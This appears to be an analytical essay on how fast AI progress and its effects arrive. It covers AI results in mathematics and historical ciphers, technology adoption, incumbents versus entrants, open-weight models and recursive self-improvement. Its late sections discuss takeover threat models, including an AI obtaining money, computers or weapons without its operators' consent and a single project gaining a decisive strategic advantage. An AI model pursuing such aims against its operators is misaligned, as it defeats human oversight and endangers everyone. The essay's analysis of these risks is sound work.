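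A series of results came between those two remarks. In May, an AI model disproved one of Paul Erdős's conjectures about distances between points. Ten AI-generated advances in mathematics and computer science followed in August. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came in September. OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that a month before that proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had expected people and AI to solve the problem together around 2050.

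*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports the effect on people entering the profession. The authors surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Almost 70 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

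The survey was informal, as its authors emphasise. They distributed it through email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also had to remember how their plans had changed. But almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release, so the survey doesn't capture any reaction to that release or to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

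One reason to suspect a threshold is that an AI weaker than research mathematicians may improve rapidly and still solve hardly any open problems, because people have already solved most of the problems within its reach. Suppose the difficulty of all problems has a spread s of 1, people have solved the easier half, and an AI's ability grows tenfold a year. The AI takes about a year to go from solving 1 percent of all problems to solving 50 percent, and contributes nothing new during that time. Three and a half months later, it can solve half of the problems people had not solved. These numbers are invented, but any steadily improving system would show a similar pattern if people had already solved nearly all the easier problems.

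Competition between mathematicians made the change more abrupt. One respondent said it was no longer possible to publish partial results, because someone might soon use AI to solve the whole problem. Another would have preferred never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with those who did. Of the respondents who answered a question about paying for AI subscriptions, 62 percent paid at least partly with their own money. Each person who starts using AI increases the pressure on others, so use can spread even if the models don't improve.

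Fear of future systems could also change people's plans before they had much use for current ones. One respondent was getting more done with AI but was more pessimistic because they expected it to overtake them within a year. Others found current models of little use. One had asked a model to prove a simple lemma, a minor result used in a larger argument, and received a faulty proof. The survey therefore measures people's expectations as well as the effects of the AI they already used.

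Three explanations could account for the run of results: capability jumped, steadily improving models crossed a threshold, or companies tried much harder. Chu describes companies deploying thousands of AI agents on a single problem, which resembles the surge of investment that Christiano thinks led to AlphaGo. The 700 solutions appeared together because OpenAI published them together, so their release date is weak evidence of how fast its models had improved. Tao's forecast shows how surprising the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was, but a smooth trend can also surprise a forecaster who misjudges how fast it is rising or how far it has to go.

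On broad measures, AI progress sped up without any very large jump in released models. A threshold, faster progress and greater effort are together enough to explain what happened in mathematics. But some of the results came from unreleased models, and a jump in those models can't be ruled out. Checking for one would require comparing successive systems with the same computing budget, as it would for matrix multiplication.

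### Historical ciphers

The engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter that had gone unread since 1809, when it informed one of Napoleon's generals of troop positions. The model took six hours, and Church needed to know very little about code-breaking or the period. He told the AFP news agency, in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". Traditional methods also work, he said, but they take so much time that historians often leave such ciphers alone.

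Church's cipher therefore went unsolved mainly because nobody had thought it worth the labour. If decoding a letter takes a specialist several weeks, only important letters justify the effort. Once it takes a hobbyist a few evenings, hundreds of less important letters become worth decoding too. The effort needed per letter can fall steadily while the number of letters solved rises suddenly.

GPT-6 Astra also used established methods to break a message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. According to an account quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026), the model chose the most promising message from a website, guessed that it contained a repeated place name, and wrote software to search for machine settings consistent with that guess. The user had only asked whether it could break any of the messages. The new element was that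 the model carried out the whole process by itself.

A task that requires several skills can also have a threshold. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that the model both transcribed Church's blurry scan and broke the code, jobs normally done by different specialists. As in the earlier example of a 50-step task, steady gains in each skill can produce a sharper rise in complete solutions.

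The speed of the change is harder to explain by steady progress alone. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps the list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of it since mid-September. Suppose the share of the list that AI could solve rose from 10 percent to 50 percent over that month. Even if AI's ability grew tenfold a year, the formula implies that s was about 0.15, so solving a hard cipher took only about 1.5 times the ability needed for an easy one. That is implausible for ciphers from different countries and centuries, and Tomokiyo says some tough ones may stay unsolved for years because there is too little related material.

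Something else must have contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in September, so the capability available to the public rose in steps even if it rose smoothly inside the companies. The first successes probably also led more people to try. A cipher that AI could have solved in June would still have counted as unsolved in September if nobody had tried to solve it with AI.

Testing older models on the same ciphers would help separate these causes. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, spent months trying several models without getting a verified solution to an important cipher. It then announced that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved one from the seventeenth century in 44 minutes. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) links to a published attempt to refute that solution. Because the solution is disputed, the contrast with the earlier failures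 is only weak evidence that the models improved suddenly.

### Why most effects take longer

In mathematics and codebreaking, few obstacles stood between a capable model and its effects. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen lists the conditions that make a problem suitable for AI: experts have already identified it, the necessary data are digital, and anyone can clearly prove or disprove an answer. A person with a subscription to an AI model can then make a discovery without getting a regulator's permission or reorganising their workplace. Most work in the economy has more of these obstacles.

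*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres on the distinction between four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, their adoption by individuals and organisations, and the wider changes that let an economy benefit. Each stage has its own pace, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its methods improve quickly.

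The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. Large gains required more than a better motor. They came roughly forty years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned factories around the flow of production and changed how they organised and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but when researchers examined its use in a hospital, they found that it had missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new systems slowly, and regulators good reason to require this. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In a 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American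 adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. Those figures are now old, but a count of users can still exaggerate how much work has changed.

A delay doesn't always make an effect gradual. If every organisation takes ten years to adopt a technology after it becomes good enough, the whole change comes ten years later and is just as abrupt. Variation in the delay is what spreads the change out. If delays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of d years and are unrelated to users' needs, the time from 10 to 90 percent adoption is about

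2.56 × √((s/g)² + d²) years.

In the market where s is 0.2, the change takes 2.4 years without delays and about 10.5 years if delays average ten years with a standard deviation of four.

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor (not Sayash Kapoor) predicted how fast one technology replaces another by combining two factors that hold the new one back. The new technology may depend on other products, standards or services that are not ready, and improvements in the products around the old technology may keep it competitive.

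| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology can still improve |
|---|---|---|
| New technology works with what already exists | Fast replacement, as when larger flash drives replaced smaller ones | Long coexistence, as with hybrid and petrol cars |
| New technology needs other things to change first | Little change, then fast replacement, as with high-definition television | Very slow replacement, as with radio tags and bar codes |

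They tested the framework on ten transitions between generations of the equipment that prints circuits onto computer chips, from 1972 to 2009, and found strong support for it. Ten cases from one industry are a small sample, but the comparison is useful because it tries to explain slow adoption instead of treating it as a fixed property of technology.

High-definition television shows how a delay can make an effect more sudden. Good screens were of little use until studios had suitable cameras and broadcasters had agreed on a standard. Screens could keep improving in the meantime, so many households were ready to buy once the programmes existed. AI could follow the same pattern if one obstacle, such as a law or a missing safety test, blocks its use across an industry. Suppose AI becomes good enough for 80 percent of an industry's tasks while a law forbids its use. When the law changes, companies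 can start using AI for all of those tasks at once, even if it took ten years to learn them.

The obstacle could also be a missing ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that AI models are less productive at work because they lack basic abilities to learn. If Patel is right, some of the delay that looks like slow adoption comes from a capability that hasn't reached its threshold. A model that learned as well as a new employee might then spread faster than electricity did, because it could adapt to existing offices. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger where the delay comes from buildings, laws or the need to establish safety, since a better model would not remove those by itself.

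Even in mathematics, understanding a result can take much longer than proving it. DeepTech reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived as about 17 million lines of computer code, and a computer could check the logic long before mathematicians could understand the ideas. In Brandenberger and colleagues' survey, one respondent's project had stalled for weeks because none of an AI-generated paper's human authors could clearly explain its main result. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt describes a future in which mathematical progress stalls despite superhuman AI, though he presents this as a scenario to avoid, not a prediction. AI's effect on mathematics therefore looks more sudden when measured by how many theorems have been proved than by how many are understood.

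### AI that does not wait for adopters

The kind of AI that Yudkowsky fears would be capable enough to bypass all of these delays. A factory must buy and install an electric motor, but an AI with aims of its own might obtain money, computers or weapons without its operators' consent. In the threshold model, differences in users' needs and delays in adoption would no longer matter. The only remaining threshold would be the level of ability at which the AI could act against people's wishes and succeed, and even a system that improved smoothly would cross it on a particular date.

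Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI's power depends on what people let it control as well as on its intelligence, and that people can restrict its access, monitor it and require approval for important actions. They also doubt that AI can far surpass people at many practical tasks. They predict that it will not greatly outperform trained forecasters on elections or become far better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's results in mathematics now show that it can overtake the best people at a difficult intellectual task, which weakens the general doubt. But these results are poor evidence about persuasion, because proving theorems doesn't require anyone's cooperation, whereas gaining power usually does.

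Church's cipher suggests a less extreme way around slow institutions. An engineer with no training in the subject was able to use AI to read the letter before any archive or university had to adopt it. Individuals could also use AI for harm, such as finding weaknesses in software, without waiting for institutions. An organisation that adopted AI slowly would delay the benefits and harms of its own use, but it would still be exposed to other people's use while it lacked AI for its own defence.

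Someone who expects gradual progress can still worry about this kind of danger, as Christiano does. In November 2026 he put the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows development down, according to Patel's summary in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). A person could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about factories and hospitals and still share that worry, because a seizure of power would not depend on how quickly such places adopt AI.

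## Whether newcomers overtake the leaders

If an AI becomes able to seize power, it will matter who built it and how close their rivals are. The evidence so far gives newcomers no clear advantage, although disruption theory suggests that they will often overtake today's leaders. In Sood and Tellis's data, for example, technologies from incumbents displaced the leading firm more often than technologies from entrants did. Economists have also asked what each kind of firm stands to gain from innovating.

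### What each firm stands to gain

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) explained why a monopolist with no fear of rivals gains less from an invention than a newcomer does. The invention would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns, while the newcomer has no such profits to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that fear of rivals can reverse this result. If a newcomer gets the invention, the monopolist has to compete, and two competing firms usually earn less between them than one monopolist. The monopolist should therefore be willing to pay more than the newcomer to get the invention first, a strategy called pre-emption.

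Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year and would earn 130 if it also sold a new product. If a newcomer sells that product instead, the newcomer earns 60 and the old firm's profit falls to 40. The newcomer gains 60 by innovating. The monopolist's gain depends on the chance, q, that the newcomer will succeed if the monopolist does nothing:

130 − [40q + 100(1 − q)] = 30 + 60q.

If no newcomer can succeed, the monopolist gains 30 from innovating, half as much as the newcomer would. If a newcomer is certain to succeed, the monopolist gains 90. In this example, the monopolist has more reason to innovate than the newcomer only if q, the probability that a newcomer succeeds, is above one half. Jennifer Reinganum used similar reasoning in the early 1980s to show that uncertainty about research can restore the newcomer's advantage.

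*Product Innovation Incentives* presents a model in which a firm that already sells the old product can gain more from a new one than an outsider would, but only if the new product is better than the old one. A disruptive product starts out worse, so at first the incumbent lacks this reason to develop it.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their argument assumes patents cannot be sold. If they can be, a newcomer that is better at research wins the race for the patent and can then sell it to the incumbent, so the company that leads the market need not be the one that is best at research.

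### Both motives in disk drives

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured these motives among hard disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998. The replacement effect explained at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. It outweighed the incumbents' strong motive to pre-empt rivals and their substantial cost advantage.

Igami's 2013 draft explains the method in detail, with slightly different estimates, and focuses on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other, then calculated how much firms would earn with different numbers of competitors. Finally, he estimated the costs of innovating that best explained when firms entered the market, adopted the new drive or left. For instance, if few firms adopt a product that looks very profitable,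 adopting it must be expensive.

The estimated cost of innovating, in the model's units, was 1.99 for incumbents and 4.60 for entrants. But the entrants' figure includes the cost of starting a business, and entrants could recover about 4.00 by selling the business, so they may still have been better at the innovation itself.

Igami then simulated the industry, removing one motive or advantage at a time. The table gives the gap between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

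| Simulation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives as estimated | 10.3 |
| No replacement effect | 5.3 |
| No pre-emption | 16.5 |
| Same innovation cost for both | 51.7 |

To remove the replacement effect, Igami split each incumbent in his model into two independent firms, one that made old drives and one that was free to make new ones. This closed about half the gap between incumbents and newcomers, which supports Christensen's advice to put a disruptive product in a separate unit. But it also suggests a different reason for the delay than Christensen's, since the modeled incumbents foresee how demand will grow and still hold back to protect sales of their old drives.

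Pre-emption also made adoption abrupt. In the model, the share of remaining incumbents that adopted the new drive each year peaked at 37 percent around 1988 and then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and another would have earned too little to justify the cost.

These results depend on the assumption that firms are rational and forecast well. Igami could not calculate standard errors for the innovation costs, so the precision of those estimates is unknown. Even so, the study makes it harder to treat an incumbent's slow response as proof that its managers misunderstood the technology.

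### Who introduces radical products

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tested the belief that large, established firms rarely introduce radical products. They identified 93 significant innovations since 1850 in types of consumer durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994, and found reliable information on 64 of them. Three experts rated each of the 64 from 1 to 9 on how different its technology was and how much more it offered users. Chandy and Tellis classed as radical the 53 innovations that averaged at least 5 on both scales.

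Incumbents, which they defined as firms selling the previous generation of product, introduced 47 percent of the radical innovations. The pattern changed greatly over time. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and large firms are those with more than 2,500 employees.

| | Before the Second World War | After it |
|---|---|---|
| All radical innovations | 30 | 23 |
| From incumbents | 8 (27%) | 17 (74%) |
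| From large firms | 5 (17%) | 17 (74%) |

Large firms were never more than about one in 400 American manufacturers, so they introduced far more than their share of innovations. Chandy and Tellis suggest that later technologies were complex enough to favour firms with money and technical staff. They also think large firms became better at innovating once they split into competing divisions. The Japanese watchmaker Hattori-Seiko, for example, set two divisions to compete and in 1969 sold the first quartz watch.

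Chandy and Tellis had to leave out 29 innovations, so their data may underrepresent small firms if large firms keep better records. They also recorded which firm sold each product first, and that firm may not have gone on to lead the market. Still, the shift after the war is too large to dismiss, and it casts doubt on predictions about AI that rely on stories of lone nineteenth-century inventors.

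Incumbents can win even when newcomers outnumber them. *Creating Radical Technologies and Competencies* (Kim, Agarwal and Goldfarb, 2026) studies bionic limbs, which use electronics and robotics to do what older artificial limbs did mechanically. About 80 percent of the firms that invested in the technology came from outside the artificial-limb industry, yet established makers of artificial limbs pioneered the products and dominated the market. They combined the components into a working limb, while many startups became their partners or were bought by them. Kim and colleagues chose this industry because it was an anomaly, so the case shows that such an outcome is possible, not that it is common.

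### Sixty years of speech recognition

Speech recognition is a branch of AI with a long commercial history. In *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies*, Marx, Gans and Hsu (2014) followed the industry from 1952, when Bell Laboratories built a machine that could recognise spoken digits, to 2010. They read about 15,000 pages of trade journals and recorded whether each company competed with established firms by selling to end users or cooperated with them, mainly by licensing its technology. They counted a company as having switched to cooperation if it competed at first and then sold itself to another firm on favourable terms. Their sample contained 579 firms and excluded publicly traded companies and consultancies.

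They expected disruptive technology to lead first to competition and then to cooperation. When a technology is new and performs poorly, an established firm can't tell whether it will improve, and adding it to existing products is expensive. The newcomer has to prove that the technology works by selling to customers itself. After that, both firms may gain from working together.

A simplified version of their model explains the delay. Suppose a technology has a chance p of proving valuable, in which case it is worth v to the incumbent in each of two periods. Adopting it now costs C. Adopting it in the second period, once its value is known, costs only sC, where s is less than 1. If we ignore discounting and any losses from the newcomer's competition, adopting now is worth 2pv − C on average, and waiting is worth p(v − sC). Waiting is therefore better if

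pv < C(1 − ps).

If p is 0.2, v is 100, C is 50 and s is 0.4, the incumbent loses 10 on average by adopting now and gains 16 by waiting. Waiting would be the right choice even though the technology might later transform the market.

Buyers had good reason to be unsure. In September 1981 one company claimed its speech recognition was 85 percent accurate. By the following summer several were claiming 99 percent, and the US National Bureau of Standards complained that nearly every vendor did so. AI companies' benchmark scores can leave customers similarly unsure, since they may not know how well a score predicts performance on their own work.

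Marx and colleagues classed three speech recognition technologies as disruptive: software that needed no special hardware, systems that listened only for certain key words, and systems that let users say anything instead of choosing from a fixed set of phrases. They found 118 firms that adopted one of these within three years of its introduction. When these firms entered the market, their systems recognised an average of about 6,800 words or phrases, against 15,700 for other firms. Their sales per employee also started lower but eventually overtook those of other firms, which fits the idea of a technology that starts out worse and improves.

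| Strategy | Firms with disruptive technology (118) | Other firms (461) |
|---|---|---|
| Competed throughout | 58.5% | 49.2% |
| Cooperated throughout | 21.2% | 36.0% |
| Competed, then cooperated | 12.7% | 7.8% |
| Cooperated, then competed | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Did both from the start | 3.4% | 1.7% |

Firms with disruptive technology made the predicted switch more often than other firms, but most of them never switched. Part of the difference arises because a larger share of them began by competing. Among firms that began that way, 15 of the 84 with disruptive technology later switched (18 percent), compared with 36 of the 263 others (14 percent).

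A hazard model, which accounts for when firms switched, gives a stronger result. Competing firms were about four times as likely to switch to cooperation in the year they adopted a disruptive technology as they were otherwise. The standard error implies a range from about 1.3 to 12.5 times. The association remained when Marx and colleagues stopped counting acquisitions as cooperation, and they found no similar association for switches from cooperation to competition. They warn that the association may not be causal, since firms choose their own strategies.

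In a post on the blog Digitopoly, Gans concluded that this process lets incumbents remain market leaders. The study tracks whether entrants cooperated, not which companies had the largest market share afterwards, so it does not measure that directly. But it identifies a way for an incumbent to survive without inventing the new technology or recognising its value early.

### When to enter and when to respond

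*Disruptive Timing* adds a choice that Marx and colleagues leave out. In its model, a newcomer decides when to enter with a new technology, and the incumbent decides when, if ever, to switch to it. General progress improves each technology for everyone, and each firm also learns from its own experience.

The best time to enter depends on how fast the new technology is improving relative to the old one. If it improves more slowly than the incumbent improves the old technology through experience, the newcomer may do best to wait while the incumbent becomes so good at the old technology that switching is no longer worthwhile. If the new technology improves quickly by comparison, the newcomer may do better to enter early and build up experience before the incumbent responds.

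A late incumbent can still keep part of the market. Let ℓ be what a firm learns about the new technology each year, and let β be how much customers' tastes vary. If the incumbent switches D years after the newcomer enters, the newcomer's share from then on is

1/(1 + e^(−ℓD/β)).

If ℓ/β is 0.5, a two-year delay leaves the newcomer with 73 percent of the market, and a four-year delay leaves it with 88 percent. The incumbent never closes the gap, because the model assumes that both firms learn at the same rate. In practice, a richer incumbent might learn faster by spending more.

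The model also allows for what the paper calls pretend disruption. As at the start of a classic disruption, the newcomer enters and the incumbent does nothing, but the new technology improves too slowly and the newcomer's share falls toward zero. These results come from a two-firm model, so we can't use them to estimate how often each outcome happens.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's rise fits only part of Christensen's pattern. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and by 2022 Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had opened it to the public only in limited trials. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It was worse than Google's search engine for looking things up, because it made up facts and couldn't search the web. But unlike a search engine, it could write, explain and program, so it created new uses much as the first desktop disk drives did.

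Google also had profits to protect. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for them. Igami's results suggest that this threat to its profits could have slowed Google even if its managers understood exactly what chatbots would become. Worry about its reputation probably mattered too, and the public evidence can't show how much each factor contributed.

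In other respects ChatGPT doesn't fit the pattern. It was not inferior to other language models, since OpenAI's were among the best in the world. Christensen's entrants built simple products from standard parts, whereas OpenAI needed expensive research and a lot of computing power, much of it paid for by Microsoft. Google also hasn't declined the way incumbents usually do. Its Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared.

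OpenAI also followed nearly the reverse of the path that Marx and colleagues predicted. In 2020 it began selling other companies access to GPT-3, which Marx and colleagues would count as cooperation. Two years later it began competing for ordinary users through ChatGPT, while continuing to sell access to its models. Anthropic also cooperates with older companies: it has taken large investments from Amazon and Google, and sells its models through their cloud services. A new company can therefore lead in AI capability while older companies own much of the computing power it uses.

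The replacement effect is weaker for today's leading AI companies than it was for Google in 2022. A model loses much of its value within months as rivals release better ones, so a company that delays a new model to protect an old one is likely to lose the customers anyway (in the earlier example, q is close to 1). According to economic theory, these companies therefore have a strong incentive to keep innovating, and there is little reason to expect them to lose their lead through complacency.

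### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify, often for less than access to a closed model costs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, to calculate how far the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI had put the lag in cybersecurity alone at six to seven months.

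Open-weight models resemble a lower attack because they are worse on the main measure but cheaper and more flexible. They do not meet Sood and Tellis's definition, however, because open and closed models work on the same scientific principles. Their makers are also not always newcomers, since Meta was already one of the largest companies in the world when it released its first Llama models in 2023.

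A steady lag also differs from Christensen's pattern, in which the cheaper product improves faster than customers' needs grow. If METR's time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a model three months behind the leader can do tasks about 56 percent as long as those the leader can do, and a model six months behind about 32 percent. If the lag stays at three months, the ratio stays at 56 percent and open-weight models never take the lead.

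Open-weight models could take much of the market even while trailing closed ones by three months. A customer who needs only a fixed level of ability can switch once an open-weight model reaches it, and the closed model's developer then has to offer something else the customer will pay for. But overshoot, in which products improve beyond what customers can use, was uncommon even in Christensen's own cases. If AI users keep finding valuable work for the best models, a three-month lead could remain worth paying for.

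For leadership in a takeoff, how far open-weight models lag behind the best existing models matters more than how far they lag behind public ones. The first lag is longer if the leading companies' unreleased models are ahead of the ones they sell. Open-weight models limit how long a company can charge high prices for a given ability, but they may do little to limit the lead of its internal systems.

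### Changes of leader without a jump

Epoch AI's index shows that a jump in performance and a change of leader can occur separately. OpenAI's o1 was well ahead of trend, but it took the record from another OpenAI model, o1-mini, so it extended an existing lead. Gemini 3 Pro later took the record from OpenAI's GPT-5 while staying close to the trend.

The lead can change often when companies have similarly capable systems. Suppose two companies' internal systems are always equally good and improve at the same steady rate. Each company releases a model every four months, and their releases are two months apart. The public lead will pass from one company to the other every two months, even though neither has made a sudden advance or been ahead internally.

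Whether a startup overtakes the incumbent is therefore weak evidence about whether AI progress has jumped. A change of leader means only that one system passed another, and the new leader's advantage can be as small as a few weeks.

### A decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

One project could also become dangerously powerful without a jump or a change of leader. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could take over the world, whether or not it tries to.

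Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's description of takeoff as resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. His example was the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of three years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and about four months when it is 100 times faster. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff.

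Kokotajlo himself set out the opposing view that no project can produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Its rivals will buy or steal many of its ideas, and they can form a coalition against it. He replied that a company can keep secrets for a few months more easily than a whole country can keep them for decades. Many commenters on the essay still doubted that a project could keep its lead.

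In a 2021 review of his own essay, Kokotajlo concluded that they were right to doubt it, but for a reason they had missed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has H useful ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain r ideas a year, the lead in years is

H/r.

With 300 secret ideas and rivals who gain 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. The lead needed for a decisive advantage also falls, from 30 years to three, so the leader still has a tenth of the lead it needs. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

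The result is different if every project relies on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compared this case to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as they speed up. A project that kept a three-year lead would gain a decisive advantage, without any jump, once the lead required fell from 30 years to three. If most progress comes from ideas that everyone shares, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

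The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of the leader's progress comes from ideas it can keep secret. AI companies publish less about their best models than they did in 2019, when Kokotajlo wrote, which makes a lasting lead more plausible now. But open-weight models trail the best public models by only months, which suggests that others can still reproduce most of what the best public models do.

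The historical comparison is also uncertain, because no country has fought the world of 30 years earlier. The closest real test may be the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to take over the world. That doesn't refute Kokotajlo, whose claim is about what a leader could do, but the United States had few bombs for most of that period. A company with a large lead in AI would likewise need time to turn that lead into military or political power, and its rivals would be improving their own systems in the meantime.

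## Whether AI that does AI research breaks the comparison

A disk drive with twice the capacity was useful to customers, but it did little to help engineers develop the next one. AI companies, by contrast, use their own systems to write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, calls this the automation of AI research and development. It uses the common term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which the process needs no people. If better AI does more research and that research produces better AI, industries without such a loop may be poor precedents for AI.

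Some older industries have also used their own products to make better ones. Engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades, and factories have long used machine tools to make machine tools. Progress in those industries stayed fairly steady, partly because people still did much of the work and did not get faster at it. In AI research, AI could take over the work that people do as well.

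### When AI takes over from people

Christiano applies his general argument about slightly worse versions to self-improvement, and expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it. In the 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he also argued that AI will take over the research when it can make progress faster than people can. If it could already go much faster, it would have taken over earlier. On this argument, AI should be improving itself at about the same pace when it takes over the research as people had been improving it.

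Suppose people double the efficiency of AI software every year. An AI that would take ten years to double it alone speeds this up by a tenth, and one that would take two years speeds it up by half. When AI can match the human pace, the two together double efficiency every six months. Christiano expected roughly this sequence, with efficiency doubling every year from people's work alone, every six months once AI did most of the work, and faster after that.

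His argument assumes that work by AI simply adds to work by people. But research may need many different tasks, some of which AI can't do. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes at most

1/(1 − f)

times as fast as before. The limit is 2 when f is one half, 10 when f is 90 percent, and 100 when f is 99 percent. The last few tasks therefore matter most, and an AI that learned to do them could speed up research enormously after a small gain in ability. That is closer to Yudkowsky's picture, although a company whose research already ran ten times as fast as before would have had plenty of warning.

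### The chain-reaction comparison

Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to the first nuclear pile, whose multiplication factor k is the average number of further neutrons each neutron produces. When k is below 1, each starting neutron leads to a limited total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, and when k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing. Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement could work the same way. Below some level of ability, each improvement an AI makes would lead to less than one further improvement and progress would die out, while slightly above that level progress would sustain itself.

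The same mathematics implies some warning, however. Suppose each improvement, whether made by people or AI, leads AI to find k more. Total progress is then 1/(1 − k) times as fast as people's own, or twice as fast when k is 0.5 and ten times as fast when k is 0.9. Developers would see research accelerating well before k reached 1. How long they would have depends on how quickly k rises. If it rises by 0.1 a year, progress goes from twice the human pace to ten times the human pace in four years, but if it rises by 0.1 a month, this takes four months. Yudkowsky's point that an almost-critical pile existed an hour before the critical one is about this interval, and we can't infer from nuclear physics how long it will be for AI.

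How fast a self-sustaining reaction grows also depends on the time between generations, not just on k. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first pile in December 1942 at a k of about 1.0006, and its output doubled roughly every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out seconds or even a minute late, which lengthened the average time between generations. Without those late neutrons, the output would have doubled every second or two. In AI research, the time between generations depends on the kind of improvement. A better way of training a large model may take months to have an effect, because someone has to train the model first, while better tools for an existing model can be in use the next day.

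### Returns to research

Feedback can be continuous and still fast. Suppose AI software takes 12 months to double in efficiency, and each later doubling takes 70 percent as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take

12 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰)/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 39 months,

instead of the 120 months they would take at the original pace. The last five doublings together take less than six months. No single improvement has to be large, but a company that released one model in month 33 and its next in month 39 would appear to have made a 32-fold leap.

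Nothing guarantees that doublings get shorter, because new ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, and each doubling takes

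2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down. The table assumes a first doubling of 12 months.

| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | About 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
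| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

The 70 percent example corresponds to an r slightly above 2. But r would not stay constant, since software can't become more efficient forever. Any acceleration would eventually end, though possibly only after AI had far surpassed people.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence on returns to research. It compared the growth of research effort with the growth of its results, and found that research productivity in the United States as a whole had halved about every 13 years. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

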